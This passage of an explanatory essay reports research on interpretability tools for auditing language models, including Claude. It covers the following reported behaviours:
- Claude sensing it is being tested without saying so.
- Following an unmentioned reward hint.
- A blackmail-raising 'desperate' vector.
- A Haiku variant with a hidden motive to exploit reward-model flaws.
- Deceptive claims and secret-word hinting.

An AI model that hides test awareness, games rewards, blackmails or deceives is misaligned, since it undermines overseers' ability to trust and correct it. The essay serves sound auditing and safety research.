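Nobody can observe directly whether Claude believes that it is in a test, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect that belief:

- They compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those Claude never said it was being tested.
- They took the difference between Claude's activations for a prompt that said it was being tested and a similar one that didn't, and used this as a steering vector. Adding it raised the measure on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
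- They made the prompts more realistic. A chemistry exam question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests, though some of the drops were small enough to be noise.

They conclude that NLAs can detect awareness that Claude doesn't express. But they say the measure is useful only for comparisons, so a score of 20% on a test doesn't mean that Claude thinks it is being tested 20% of the time. The "any of 50" rule is also arbitrary. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less than Claude openly expressed.

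Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but they don't accept that it must be a belief about being tested. A state that tracks artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would pass all three checks. Two flagged transcripts from real use give this objection some support, because both were conversations about designing evaluations and the measure had apparently picked up the topic. The steering vector could also carry the topic of testing rather than a belief about being tested.

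A better check would separate whether a prompt looks artificial from whether it is a test. When a student pastes in an exam question and asks for help, the prompt looks artificial but isn't a test of Claude. Researchers could also write a natural-looking request and state separately that it is a test. A belief about being tested should depend on the facts of the situation rather than the style of the prompt. The current measure may still be good enough for a developer who only wants to find tests that look artificial.

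A much simpler experiment gives some evidence that an NLA can reveal more than the topic. Claude Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but a line of code in the prompt showed a reward for even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers brought a penalty. They rebuilt activations from the old and new descriptions and added the difference to Claude's activation at one token. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they added a random vector.

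Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence of a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of the task instructions could have the same effect. Claude's preference for even numbers was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Mentioning a cause without identifying it

To explain why a model did something, an auditor needs to know what would have made it do something else. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found thousands of odd behaviours in open models and investigated them by editing the prompts. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could return. When the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30 responses.

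They then asked other models to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. Some saw only the transcript. Others could also use SAE latents, NLAs, or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved the predictions. The NLA text usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. So an auditor could read NLA text that mentions the parameter names and the wrong range, and still not know that one caused the other.

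### Two expensive mistakes

One mistake is to trust a label for a signal that the model doesn't use, or uses for something else. A developer who turned Llama's "tactical deception" latent down to its minimum might believe that the model was now more honest, even though it still generated the claim that it was a snail. Gemma's "truth" probe carries a similar risk, because the latents it helped to find mostly pushed the model towards answering "True". A developer misled by either label would have less reason to keep looking for the real problem, which would remain.

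The opposite mistake is to miss a concept because it has a different name or none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI auditors investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. This version had learned to exploit flaws in the reward model, the system that scored its answers in training, which gave it dozens of odd habits. SAE latents revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. Similarly, someone who searched a list of labels for "blackmail" or "deception" would have missed the "desperate" vector that made Claude blackmail more often.

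Changing the pattern and observing what happens can expose the first mistake. Auditors can avoid the second by comparing activations from lies and honest answers with nearly the same wording, then naming any difference they find. An NLA can suggest names that nobody has thought to look for, but those names need testing too.

### Using a detector that often fails

Even an unreliable deception detector can be useful. Smith and colleagues have doubts about how to evaluate such detectors, but they say that one "with any signal at all" could reduce risk, for example by helping people decide what to investigate.

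Suppose a model deceives someone in 100 of 100,000 transcripts, and a detector flags 30% of the deceptive transcripts and 1% of the honest ones. People who check all 1,029 flagged transcripts will find 30 cases of deception, while the same number of randomly chosen transcripts would contain about one. The detector is therefore useful for finding cases. But the lack of a flag is almost no reassurance that a transcript is honest, because 0.07% of the 98,971 unflagged transcripts are deceptive, compared with 0.1% of all transcripts.

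The best evidence that an imperfect tool helps in practice comes from the audit of the modified Haiku. Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data found the hidden motive 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. When auditors could search the early training data, which contained documents about the reward-model flaws, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing.

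NLAs also helped researchers trace a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA text suggested that Claude had inferred well before it replied that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. After that, it no longer mattered much whether every sentence from the NLA was true.

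A tool that misses something at most points in a transcript can still help an auditor find it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to 12 models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14–27% of positions, so an auditor would probably miss it after reading one description but have a good chance of finding it after reading many. Generating descriptions for every position often takes too much compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover more than about ten thousand tokens of a transcript. Probes need less compute, so they are better suited to constant monitoring.

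These successes come from audits, where people had time to follow up leads, and they don't show how well a detector would work on live traffic. In a November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They say it isn't clear whether current methods are "suitable and sufficient" for the serious failures that behavioural tests don't handle well. They list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks, and discuss how to combine evidence from inside a model with tests of its behaviour. Here, that would mean also checking a random sample of the 98,971 transcripts without a flag.
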